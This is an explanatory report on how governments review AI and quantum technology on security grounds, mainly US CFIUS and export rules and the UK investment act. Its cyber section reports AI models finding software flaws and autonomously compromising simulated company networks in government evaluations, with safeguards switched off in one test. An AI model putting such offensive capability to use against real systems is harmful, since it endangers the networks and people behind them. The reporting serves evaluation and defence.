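# National security review of artificial intelligence, quantum computing and other emerging technologies, and what it means for companies

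## Why governments review AI and quantum work on security grounds

In a national security review, a government examines a commercial or scientific activity for the harm it could do to the country's defence or safety, then allows it, forbids it or attaches conditions. The activity may be a foreign investor's purchase of a chip designer, a shipment of laboratory equipment, or the release of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. For most of the twentieth century, governments used these powers mainly on weapons makers and their suppliers. They now also use them on companies that have never sold anything to a military, and most governments treat AI and quantum technology as high priorities for review.

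AI and quantum computing are dual-use technologies, meaning they have both civilian uses and military or intelligence uses. An AI model that helps a programmer find and fix a software flaw can also help an intruder find it. A large enough quantum computer built to simulate battery materials could also decrypt another country's messages. Governments have long experience with dual-use goods. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) describes an American system that restricts exports of these goods alongside arms and nuclear materials.

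"Emerging technology" is a newer and looser idea. The section of the U.S. Code headed *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* requires the President to run a standing process to identify technologies that are essential to national security and not already covered by older categories of controlled technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on dual-use items, does much of this work. According to the bureau's *Emerging Technology Division*, its staff weigh how mature a technology is, whether the United States leads in it, where the supply chain runs and whether foreigners can get it elsewhere. Officials therefore judge what counts as emerging, and a technology can be decades old in the laboratory when they apply the label. In the export rules, "technology" means the information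 needed to develop, produce or use an item, as the bureau's *Emerging Technologies* explains, so controls can cover know-how as well as hardware.

### From arms makers to data, chips and AI

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body, has reviewed foreign investment since 1975, at first under executive orders. Congress wrote the review process into law in 1988, when, according to the Congressional Research Service, the main worry was Japanese firms buying American defence-related companies. Congress passed a second law in 2007, after a company from the United Arab Emirates tried to take over commercial operations at six US ports.

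By then the idea of a sensitive asset had already moved from weapons to infrastructure, and it later extended to chips and personal data. President Trump blocked a Chinese investment firm's purchase of Lattice Semiconductor in 2017 and Broadcom's purchase of Qualcomm in 2018. Both cases appear in the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2018). The 2019 edition adds the case of Grindr, a dating app whose Chinese owner the committee had pressed to sell because of what a foreign government might learn from users' personal data. Those records could expose soldiers and officials to blackmail, even though Grindr had no defence contracts or advanced engineering to steal.

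Two statutes that became law on 13 August 2018 turned these cases into a system. One was the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act. The Congressional Research Service's *CFIUS Reform* (2018) explains that its supporters worried about Chinese investment in American high-tech companies and the loss of technological leadership. Until then the committee could act only on deals that gave a foreigner control, so an investor could take a smaller stake and gain access to intellectual property without review. Chambers' *Recent changes to the CFIUS process* identifies this gap as the rationale for the reform. The act extended review to some of those smaller stakes.

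The other statute, the Export Control Reform Act, gave the export rules a permanent legal basis. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) links the act's mandate on emerging technologies to the investment reform. Once the Commerce Department controls the export of an item, the company that makes it may count as a "critical technology" business when a foreign investor seeks to invest. In November 2018 the department asked for public comment on 14 technical areas, including AI and quantum information.

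European governments followed a little later. *Tech Takes the Helm* (Graham, Wright and Vojnits, 2026) reports that the number of EU member states with a mechanism for screening foreign investment rose from twelve in 2017 to 25 of 27 by March 2026. The United Kingdom introduced a dedicated screening regime in January 2022. In the 2024/25 financial year, more than a fifth of the deals that British ministers called in for in-depth review involved AI.

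### The case for AI: cyber capability

Officials worry about AI in several military and intelligence settings, but the most concrete public evidence concerns breaking into computers. *Project Glasswing* (2026), published by the AI developer Anthropic on 7 April, introduced Claude Mythos Preview and announced that the company did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic reported that over a few weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human steering. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

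Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems first. It explained this in national security terms, saying that such abilities would spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely. Anthropic was describing its own product, but the maintainers of the affected software did patch the flaws that it named. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records sceptics' objection that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a fair argument against treating Mythos Preview as unique, but it is hardly reassuring for a government, because it means that two companies had the capability.

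The AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government, provided an outside check. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a small company's network, which the institute thought would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The network was weakly defended and unmonitored, so the institute would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended network successfully.

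In December the institute had results from a harder network, Zero Energy, which it had spent five months building with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The detailed figures come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

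The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A member of the public using the released product could not expect the same result. But safeguards do little against a thief who copies the model or a state that trains its own, and security agencies have to plan for those cases. The lack of defenders is a more serious limit on what the test shows. One way a model can meet OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cyber capability is to produce working attacks on many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. The British institute considers its results consistent with that rating for both Astra models, but attacking one simulated network is some way short of attacking many real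 systems.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). But the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models (also called open-weight models), whose trained parameters anyone can download. In 2025, open models trailed the leading closed models by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks. The AI Security Institute has since measured a smaller gap, though it cautioned that this might not hold for the latest jumps in capability. If the gap stays that small, restricting the leading models gives defenders only some months to repair their systems. Under Executive Order 14409, the US government nonetheless uses cyber capability to decide which models to examine before release.

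### The case for quantum: codes and sensors

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, physical systems such as single atoms or tiny superconducting circuits. Until someone measures it, a qubit can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of 0 and 1. The weights, or amplitudes, determine the probability of each result. A full description of *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ amplitudes, so 50 qubits need about a quadrillion. Measurement returns only one result, so a quantum computer cannot simply try every answer and read off the right one. A useful algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out.

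The mathematician Peter Shor published such an algorithm in 1994, and it is the main reason that intelligence agencies care about quantum computing. RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods, relies on a public number *N* that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who recovers the primes can work out the private key. Shor's method turns this into a search for a repeating pattern:

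1. Choose a number *a* that has no factor in common with *N*, and consider the remainders when *a*, *a*², *a*³ and so on are divided by *N*. They repeat after some number of steps, *r*.
2. Find *r*. For a large *N* the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to list. A quantum computer prepares a superposition of many exponents, computes all their remainders together, and then applies an operation (the quantum Fourier transform) that reinforces the results which reveal *r* and cancels most of the others.
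3. If *r* is even, calculate *a* to the power *r*/2, and look for factors that *N* shares with the numbers one below and one above the result. If this fails, start again with another *a*.

With *N* = 15 and *a* = 7, dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so *r* is 4. Half of *r* is 2, and 7² is 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the prime factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the prime factor 5.

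Elliptic-curve encryption uses a different puzzle. The public key is a point on a curve, which the owner reaches by adding a fixed starting point to itself a secret number of times. Finding the secret number is again a matter of finding a hidden period, and a variant of Shor's algorithm does it. (Researchers also use AI to look for weaknesses in encryption on ordinary computers, which raises separate questions about publication.)

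Encrypted messages are at risk even before a quantum computer exists that can break the encryption. Two computers setting up a secure connection commonly agree on a temporary key using a method that such a machine could break. An eavesdropper who records the whole exchange could use a quantum computer years later to recover the key and read everything that followed. A diplomatic cable sent in 2026 that must stay secret for 25 years is therefore at risk from any such machine built before 2051. New encryption protects future traffic but not copies already taken. This explains the urgency of adopting post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist quantum attack. Defense One's *Executive orders seek to hasten quantum computing—and guard against its use* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in June setting deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for important systems to change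 over.

Current machines cannot do this. Qubits are fragile and make frequent errors, so a long calculation needs error correction, which combines many physical qubits into one reliable one. At the June signing, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright, speaking as the programme's sponsor, said "We're not there yet". He promised an error-corrected machine useful to scientists within the current administration, which ends in January 2029. Even if he is right, a computer useful for chemistry may still be far too small to break a full-length RSA key.

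Quantum sensors may matter to armed forces sooner than quantum computers, because they do not depend on a large error-corrected machine. Submarines and aircraft that lose satellite signals navigate by measuring their own acceleration and rotation, and small errors accumulate until they can check their position against an outside reference. Freshfields' *Quantum Disentangled #3* (2026) explains how a sensor that uses ultra-cold atoms as its reference can reduce this drift. A submarine carrying nuclear missiles could then stay hidden for longer and still know its position, which would make its threat of retaliation more credible. The paper also lists submarine tracking and the detection of underground structures as uses. Tracking would weaken the deterrent that better navigation supports, and governments do not want rivals to gain either capability first.

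### Five things a government can control

Once a government decides that a technology is sensitive, it can act at five points.

| What it controls | What it can stop or put conditions on | An example from the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A foreign investor's purchase of a domestic company, or of a stake in one | Review by CFIUS |
| Outgoing money | Domestic investors' funding of certain foreign companies | The Treasury's outbound investment rule, in effect since January 2025 |
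| Exports | The transfer of chips, machines, software or know-how to another country or a foreign person | Export licences from the Commerce Department |
| Release and publication | The release of an AI model or the publication of a research result | Testing of AI models under Executive Order 14409 |
| Its own purchases | A supplier's access to government contracts | A supply-chain risk designation, which shuts a supplier out of some or all federal work |

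Each control leaves a gap that another may close. A rival state that cannot buy a quantum company can try to import its equipment. If export rules prevent that, it can build its own company, perhaps with American investors' money and advice. These controls do little once the designs are on a public website. One control can also trigger another. Freshfields notes that when the United States restricted exports of certain quantum computing items in September 2024, the companies working on them very likely became critical technology businesses for CFIUS purposes, so even a minority foreign investment could require a filing.

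### The dispute over "national security"

All five kinds of control rest on the term "national security", which the main statutes do not define precisely. The US investment law specifies only that it includes homeland security, and the British act does not define it at all. Critics object that officials can use such a term for aims that have little to do with defence, such as protecting a domestic industry, gaining leverage in a trade dispute or responding to a public outcry.

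They have some evidence. CFIUS had cleared the ports deal before opposition in Congress defeated it, although the facts of the transaction had not changed. In the Qualcomm case, a central concern was that Broadcom, then based in Singapore, would cut research spending and leave the Chinese company Huawei to dominate the next generation of mobile networks. That concern was as much about industrial competition as about defence. European governments also mixed the two. Graham and colleagues recount that when France, Germany and Italy asked for EU-level action in 2017, part of their complaint was that European investors lacked the same opportunities in the buyers' home countries.

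Defenders of the broad reading of national security can argue that legislators chose it. Under the Export Control Reform Act, national security requires the United States to "maintain its leadership in the science, technology, engineering, and manufacturing sectors" (quoted in MassPoint PLLC, 2018). On that view, officials who protect commercial strength as part of security are applying the law as written. But this reading leaves very little outside national security. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) advises investors to expect economic and national security to become "increasingly inseparable".

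Governments give two main reasons for leaving the term undefined. The first is that threats change faster than statutes. Nobody drafting the 1988 law, for example, would have listed a dating app's records. The second is that a precise definition would show a hostile buyer how to design a deal around it. Experience before 2018 supports this second reason, because investors could avoid review by structuring deals to fall just short of the legal definition of "control". But that experience concerned which deals officials may examine, and it does not show that the law must also leave unstated the harms they may consider. A legislature could list those harms and still leave the list of technologies open.

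Governments have defined which deals they review more precisely than how they judge them. British law names 17 sectors, including AI and quantum technologies, in which certain acquisitions require advance approval. A buyer can check whether its deal falls in one of these sectors, but it has no comparable text to help it predict the government's decision.

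## How the United States reviews foreign investment

CFIUS has nine voting members. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and the others head the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, and two White House offices, one for trade and one for science and technology policy. The Director of National Intelligence has no vote but analyzes the threat each deal poses. CFIUS can clear a deal or attach conditions to it, but only the President can prohibit one.

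### Which deals CFIUS can review

CFIUS can review any deal that would give a foreign person control of a US business. eCFR's *Control*, the federal regulation, defines control as the power, used or unused, to decide important matters such as the sale of a company's main assets, the closure of a laboratory or the dismissal of senior managers. An investor can have this power without a majority of the shares. In one of the regulation's examples, a foreign private equity fund has control with only 7% of the voting shares because it can also terminate the company's significant contracts. In another, an investor with 9% has control because it can veto the dismissal of senior executives. An investor with 13%, one of seven board seats and only standard protections for minority shareholders does not have control.

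Since the 2018 reform, CFIUS has also been able to review some smaller stakes in what the regulations call "TID US businesses". The letters stand for technology, infrastructure and data: these companies work with critical technologies or critical infrastructure, or hold sensitive personal data. According to FindLaw's *Covered investment*, a stake without control falls within review if it gives the foreign investor any of the following:

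- access to important technical information that the company has not made public
- a board seat, the right to nominate a director, or the right to observe board meetings
- a say, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about the company's critical technology, personal data or infrastructure.

A company can still send its investors ordinary news. FindLaw's *Material nonpublic technical information* gives the example of a company that tells a fund when it has completed a prototype. The fund has not gained access to technical information, because the message contains no technical details.

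The regulations define "critical technologies" mainly by reference to export control lists. These cover weapons, nuclear equipment, dangerous biological agents, many dual-use items and the emerging technologies that the Commerce Department controls under the 2018 export law. A quantum hardware maker is likely to qualify as a TID business because of its equipment, while an AI developer that makes nothing on the lists may still qualify because of its data. In one of the regulations' examples, available on FindLaw, a credit reporting agency is a TID business because it keeps consumer reports on more than a million people.

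Some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are exempt from parts of these rules. CFIUS can also review certain purchases of land near military bases, ports and airports.

### When filing is compulsory

Most companies can choose whether to tell CFIUS about a deal, but they must file in two situations. The first is when an investor in which a foreign government has a substantial interest is acquiring a substantial interest in a TID business. The second, which matters more to most technology start-ups, depends on export controls. Under the rules in eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*, the test is whether the company would need US government permission to export its critical technology to the investor. The test applies even if the company doesn't plan to export anything.

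The parties must also check whether exporting the technology to the investor's owners would require a licence. The U.S. Treasury Department applies this test to anyone who holds at least 25% of the voting interest in the investor. In the regulation's example, a company based in country F buys an American manufacturer whose technology can be exported to country F without a licence. However, a citizen of country G owns 25% of the buyer, and exports to country G do need a licence, so the parties must file. Most exceptions in the export rules do not remove this duty. The investment rules recognise only three, and two of those, including one for encryption products, only in part.

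An American-managed fund with foreign investors can avoid the filing requirement as long as those investors stay passive. If a start-up in the fund's portfolio gives one of them technical information, that investor's indirect stake can require a separate filing.

Companies with no duty to file may still want to, because once CFIUS has cleared a deal, it can reopen the case only in limited circumstances, such as a material misstatement or a serious breach of the agreed conditions. It can examine an unfiled deal years after completion. In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS said it had found thousands of potential unfiled transactions. It looked into 90 of them, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. The risk of such a request is therefore small for an ordinary company, but probably higher for a Chinese buyer of a chip business.

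### From filing to decision

The parties can file a short declaration or a full written notice, even where filing is compulsory.

| Stage | Time allowed | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 30 days | CFIUS clears the deal, asks for a full notice, starts its own review, or tells the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion |
| Draft notice, then formal notice | Generally 10 business days for each response | CFIUS comments on the draft, then accepts the formal notice |
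| Review | 45 days | CFIUS clears the deal or opens an investigation |
| Investigation | 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances | CFIUS clears the deal, with or without conditions, or refers it to the President |
| President's decision | 15 days | The President allows, suspends or prohibits the deal |

If CFIUS cannot reach a conclusion on a declaration, the parties may complete the deal, but they have no protection against a later review.

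Once CFIUS accepts a notice, the stages add up to 120 days at most. But a case can last much longer, because the parties can withdraw the notice with the committee's approval and refile it, which restarts the 120-day limit. They usually do this when CFIUS has told them the deal poses a risk and they want more time to consider the committee's conditions.

Government shutdowns also suspend the committee's deadlines, and those between October 2025 and April 2026 did so for more than 120 days in total. The committee reported that it cleared 67% of the transactions filed in 2025 within the first 30 or 45 days, but it did not count the suspended days, so some investors in those transactions waited far longer.

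### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) describes a risk assessment with three parts. Threat is whether the investor, or a government that can give it orders, has the intent and ability to do harm. Vulnerability refers to weak points in the American business. A bakery, for example, has few that a hostile investor could exploit. Consequence is the damage to national security that would result if the investor exploited those weak points.

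CFIUS keeps its analysis of individual cases confidential. Its published list of concerns nevertheless gives a fair idea of what it would look for in an AI developer. On threat, it would want to know who stands behind the investor and whether the investor has ties to a rival AI laboratory or a foreign intelligence service. Vulnerability would depend on what the investor could reach:

- **Weights**, the numbers that a model learns in training, are files. An investor's employee with enough access could copy them, and the company could never get them back. A foreign state could then run the model without its safeguards, perhaps to attack computer networks.
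- **Training data** may include medical records or confidential business documents. The methods a company uses to select and clean its data can also help a competitor build a better model.
- **User data** may reveal the health problems, unpublished software or business plans that people have typed into a chatbot. A foreign intelligence service could use such records for blackmail, as officials feared in the Grindr case.

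A quantum hardware maker has less that can be copied quickly. Much of its value lies in how its engineers fabricate and calibrate devices, so an investor could learn a great deal from laboratory visits and technical meetings. If few other companies make a component, a foreign owner could also send the output abroad and leave American laboratories short. Such an investment might help a rival state get a codebreaking computer or a better submarine navigation sensor sooner.

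Officials need technical knowledge to judge such claims. In 2025 the Treasury set up an Office of Research and Analysis, staffed by scientists, engineers and data specialists, to help investigate foreign investments. They could check, for example, whether a company's internal permissions prevent an investor from reaching its model weights.

### Conditions and penalties

If CFIUS finds a risk, it can negotiate a mitigation agreement, in which the parties accept binding conditions in return for clearance. Most of these conditions limit what the investor can access or influence, because they can do little about its intentions. Agreements and conditions in 2025 included limits on sharing intellectual property, separate computer networks, restrictions on contact between the investor and the business, and guarantees of supply to the US government. Some required a government-approved security officer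 or board member.

Cleary Trade Watch explains that CFIUS can require the parties to give a substantive response to its proposed terms within three business days, although it can grant an extension. If the parties miss the deadline, CFIUS can reject their notice. A start-up whose directors must agree to separate its networks or exclude an investor from technical meetings would do well to decide which terms it would accept before the proposal arrives.

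At the end of 2025, the committee was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions. Its agencies made 40 site visits that year, enough to cover at most about one in six. They also use outside auditors and regular company reports, but much of the monitoring depends on companies reporting their own failures to comply.

The Treasury raised the maximum penalties, effective 26 December 2024. According to Mondaq's *Treasury Finalizes Rule Increasing CFIUS Penalties and Expanding Enforcement Powers*, failing to make a compulsory filing can cost up to $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. ACI reports that the maximum for a material misstatement rose from $250,000 to $5 million. The maximum for breaching a mitigation agreement can be higher because it also depends on the value of the investment.

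Fines are much rarer than these maximums might suggest. In August 2024, CFIUS announced a $60 million penalty, its largest until then, according to Mondaq's *CFIUS Announces $60 Million Penalty and Debuts New Enforcement Website*. In 2025 it formally found two failures to make mandatory filings. It also acknowledged that many breaches do not lead to a penalty.

### Example: an 8% stake in a quantum start-up

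Suppose a foreign fund agrees to pay $4 million for 8% of an American start-up and the right to send an observer to its board meetings. The start-up makes electronics that control qubits, and it would need a licence to export them to the fund's home country. The fund has foreign managers, has no government owners, and does not qualify for an exemption.

The observer seat is enough to bring the deal within review because the electronics are a critical technology, even though the fund would not control the company. The licence requirement means the parties must file, at least 30 days before completion. The maximum penalty for failing to do so is $5 million, which is more than the whole investment.

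The case might proceed as follows in 2027, using response times close to the 2025 averages:

1. On 1 March, the parties sign a binding agreement. This fixes the date for deciding whether the company's products are critical technologies. If the electronics had first come under control on 2 March, the parties would have had no duty to file.
2. They submit a declaration on 8 March, and CFIUS accepts it on 15 March.
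3. The 30-day assessment ends on 14 April. CFIUS could clear the deal at this point, but it asks for a full notice.
4. The parties submit a draft on 26 April and respond to the committee's comments. CFIUS accepts their formal notice on 14 May.
5. The 45-day review ends on 28 June, and an investigation begins the next day.
6. On 2 August, CFIUS proposes that the observer leave the room when directors discuss circuit designs and that the fund receive no technical files. The parties have until 5 August to respond.
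7. They accept, and CFIUS clears the deal by 13 August, when the investigation period ends.

If the parties had refused, CFIUS could have referred the case to the President, who would have had until 28 August to decide. The parties could instead have asked to withdraw and refile. If CFIUS had accepted a new notice on 13 August, the second review and investigation could have lasted until 12 November.

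A full notice would have been quicker. If the parties had submitted a draft on 8 March, the first 45-day review could have ended on about 10 May, seven weeks earlier than it did. But they could not have known this in advance, because CFIUS clears most declarations. More simply, they could have avoided CFIUS review altogether by giving the fund its 8% stake without an observer seat, technical access or any say in the start-up's decisions.

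### The 2025 figures

CFIUS examined 347 filings in 2025.

| Result | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Declarations** | **140** | |
| Cleared | 92 | 66% |
| Full notice requested | 36 | 26% |
| **Notices** | **207** | |
| Investigated | 114 | 55% |
| Withdrawn | 61 | 29% |
| Withdrawn and later refiled | 51 | 25% |
| Subject to any mitigation measure or condition | 25 | 12% |
| Cleared with a mitigation agreement or order | 15 | 7% |
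| Prohibited by the President | 2 | 1% |

The 347 filings represent at most 310 separate deals, because parties refiled 37 of the withdrawn notices within the same year. The number of deals is lower still if any of the 36 requests for a full notice led to one that year.

Refiling also affects the ranking of investors by country. Chinese investors accounted for the most notices, 33, ahead of Japanese investors with 23. When CFIUS counted each deal only once, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada ranked highest. This suggests that Chinese investors had to refile more often.

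The 12% figure for mitigation also needs careful interpretation because it includes temporary measures and conditions on deals that the parties later abandoned. Seven deals fell through after CFIUS either found no adequate conditions or proposed conditions that the parties rejected. The committee therefore stops more deals through negotiation than the President does by order.

Critical technology companies accounted for 166 filings, or 48% of the total, counting refilings. Japanese investors were involved in 20 of them and Chinese investors in eight. The report does not show how many concerned AI or quantum computing, because CFIUS classifies companies by standard industry codes that have no category for either. Notices involving makers of semiconductors and other electronic components rose from four in 2024 to 17 in 2025, although some of these may be refilings. The figures omit investors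 who dropped a deal before filing or never proposed one, so they cannot show how much investment the system deters.

### The two prohibitions

Both presidential orders concerned Chinese-controlled buyers that had completed their purchases without clearance. President Trump issued the second order in January 2026, but CFIUS counts it in its 2025 figures because the review began that year.

Jupiter Systems is a Californian producer of video technology that US government agencies use, according to *President Trump Issues CFIUS Divestment Order of Chinese-owned Jupiter Systems* (2025). Suirui International, the Hong Kong subsidiary of a Chinese company, completed its purchase of Jupiter on 28 February 2020. More than five years later, on 8 July 2025, President Trump gave the owners 120 days to sell. The Treasury, quoted in DealStreetAsia's *Trump blocks acquisition of equipment supplier Jupiter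 Systems by HK firm*, was concerned that Jupiter products used in military and critical infrastructure settings might be compromised.

*Regarding the Acquisition of Jupiter Systems, LLC by Suirui International Co., Limited* (2025), an order published in the Federal Register, required Suirui to sell its shares in Jupiter and immediately stop accessing the company's source code and technical information. Suirui also had to destroy or transfer any copies by the time of the sale, though no order can show what the owners had already learned in five years. Until the sale, Suirui had to report to CFIUS every week, and it had to give the committee 30 days to object to a proposed buyer.

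The other case involved indium phosphide, a semiconductor material used in lasers and light detectors for fibre-optic networks. HieFo, a Delaware company, bought the indium phosphide chip business of EMCORE, a New Jersey corporation, on 30 April 2024, for $3 million according to GDN Online. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders HieFo Corporation to Divest EMCORE Corporation Chip and Wafer* names HieFo's co-founders as Genzao Zhang and Harry Moore. One of them had been an engineering vice-president at EMCORE. The White House order, *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation*, describes HieFo as controlled by a Chinese citizen and gives it 180 days to sell.

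The U.S. Treasury Department's *Statement on the President’s Decision Ordering the Divestment of Interests* identifies a risk that HieFo could gain access to EMCORE's intellectual property and expertise, and a risk that it could divert the supply of chips away from the United States. HieFo had filed only after an investigation by the CFIUS team that looks for unfiled deals. HieFo was incorporated in the United States and the price was low, but neither fact protected it. If a former EMCORE engineer already had much of the expertise, though, a forced sale could protect the factory and its supply better than it could protect the knowledge.

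### Faster treatment for allies

On 21 February 2025, the White House issued its America First Investment Policy, which aims to attract money from allies while restricting investment from China. NTD's *Trump Orders Chinese Company to Divest From US Business* reports that the restrictions are to cover sectors including technology, critical infrastructure, energy and health care. Allied investors are to get a fast track if they can show "verifiable distance and independence" from foreign adversaries, a phrase quoted in Squire Patton Boggs' *Public Comments Closing Soon on Known Investor Program*.

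The Treasury's answer is the Known Investor Program, which CFIUS has been testing since May 2025 with a sample of frequent filers, who voluntarily answer a long questionnaire before they have a deal to file. The Treasury asked for public comments in February 2026. Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program* lists the proposed entry requirements, which include previous dealings with CFIUS, a clean compliance record and limited ties to adversary countries through owners, staff and suppliers. A foreign fund making its first American investment would gain nothing, and Pillsbury points out that the main beneficiaries are likely to be frequent filers from countries that CFIUS considers low-risk.

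One objection is that favouring allies while treating everyone else unpredictably turns a security review into a tool of foreign policy. Governments fall in and out of favour for reasons unrelated to a particular investor. The Treasury has also begun to include investment security commitments in trade agreements, which makes it harder to keep the review separate from trade negotiations.

The Nippon Steel case strengthens the objection. President Biden prohibited the Japanese company from buying U.S. Steel, and President Trump reopened the case and reversed the decision. A defender can reply that the deal had changed, because the companies accepted a national security agreement that gave the US government some rights in U.S. Steel. But outsiders cannot see enough of the confidential record to tell whether the agreement reduced a real risk or merely gave the President a better bargain. The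 law also bars courts from reviewing a President's decision to prohibit a deal.

The Treasury argues that vetting investors in advance makes reviews more efficient without changing the legal test. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) notes that participation does not guarantee an outcome or remove a duty to file. The Treasury's argument is a good defence of the programme, because much of the threat assessment concerns the investor, and officials need not repeat all of it each time a familiar pension fund invests. They would still have to examine the vulnerability of each American company.

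The department also says that its decisions in individual cases do not reflect a general position on any country. That claim is harder to reconcile with the record, since nine of the eleven buyers whom presidents have blocked were Chinese or had Chinese owners, and the 2025 policy singles out China. But American intelligence agencies regard China as a leading source of economic espionage, so a test based only on risk could also block mostly Chinese buyers. Investors cannot tell whether a decision in their own case reflects risk or a general position on their country.

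Some outside commentators want stronger rules for the programme. *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews* (Swift and Soh, 2026), written for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argues for them. The Treasury could help settle the dispute by publishing review times for known investors and for comparable applicants outside the programme. In August 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described the programme as a proposal.

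## Investment review in the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Canada

The American quantum start-up in the last example had to file with CFIUS before selling a foreign fund an 8% stake with an observer seat. Neither side would have had to notify the government if the start-up had been British, but if it had been Japanese, the fund might have needed clearance before buying any shares. These governments are concerned about much the same harms as CFIUS, but their thresholds, deadlines and penalties differ, and several are rewriting their rules.

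### How the British act works

Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers in the Cabinet Office decide cases on the advice of officials in its Investment Security Unit. A buyer, British or foreign, must notify them and wait for approval if the target works in one of 17 sensitive sectors and the buyer's shares or votes would rise above 25% or 50%, or reach 75%. The same duty applies if the buyer gains enough votes to pass or block any class of company resolution.

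Ministers can also "call in" deals that nobody had to notify. These include smaller stakes that give the buyer material influence over a company's policy, and purchases of assets such as patents or laboratory equipment. Ministers generally have five years from completion to call in a deal, but only six months once they know about it. The fund with the 8% stake would therefore face some risk of a later review if its observer had real influence, and it could remove that risk by notifying voluntarily.

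In the United Kingdom, a notifiable deal completed without approval is void, so in law the buyer never acquired the shares. Any votes it has cast and any later sale can be challenged. In the United States, by contrast, an unfiled deal stands unless the government acts against it. Under UK law, the buyer also risks a fine of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher, and individuals can go to prison for up to five years.

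A buyer that discovers it has missed a mandatory notification can ask ministers to validate the deal retrospectively. Such mistakes are evidently not rare. According to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), the government received 42 retrospective filings in the year to March 2026, alongside 1,135 mandatory and 147 voluntary ones.

Once officials accept a notification, ministers have 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in. A called-in deal faces up to 30 more working days of review, which ministers can extend by 45, and by more if the buyer agrees. The clock stops while officials wait for information they have formally demanded. The Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026) reports that the government met the first deadline in every case in 2025–26. That deadline excludes the time officials take to accept a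 filing, which averaged 11 working days, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026). Including that wait, a deal that used every stage and the 45-day extension, without any pause or voluntary extension, would take about 116 working days, or just over 23 weeks.

### What counts as AI or quantum technology in Britain

The British regulations define AI as technology that lets a device or software perceive its environment through data, interpret that data in a way designed to approximate human cognition, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions towards a goal. A company falls within the AI sector if it researches, develops or produces things that use AI for advanced robotics, for cyber security, or to identify or track people, objects or events.

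This definition has some odd results. A small firm whose cameras count shoppers may be in the sector because it tracks people. A company training a general-purpose language model is covered only if one of the three purposes applies, although a model that finds software flaws would presumably qualify through cyber security. Taylor Wessing (2026) calls the tracking test a significant source of uncertainty.

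The quantum sector is easier to identify. It covers companies that develop or produce quantum computers, sensors, communications and related systems. It also includes post-quantum cryptography, so a software company with no quantum hardware could need approval for a sale.

The UK government has promised to redefine the AI sector. It set out its decisions in March in *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), after a consultation that drew 41 responses. Most companies that only use AI, including AI they license, would fall outside the new definition. Companies that create or modify AI systems would still be covered, and the original proposal would also have added work that improves AI capabilities or speeds up computation. Some respondents wanted a threshold based on computing power, but the government did not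 include one in its list of revisions.

A new semiconductor sector would combine the existing computing hardware sector with the semiconductor parts of the advanced materials sector. Critical minerals and water would also become separate sectors, bringing the total to 19. The government kept the semiconductor sector broad because so many other technologies depend on chips.

The changes will not reduce the number of filings much. Taylor Wessing reports an official estimate that the original proposals would lead to between about 10 fewer and about 35 more notifications a year, compared with a total of more than 1,300. The changes need secondary legislation, which was still pending in late September 2026, so a company signing a deal then had to use the old definitions.

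### British orders on chips and quantum equipment

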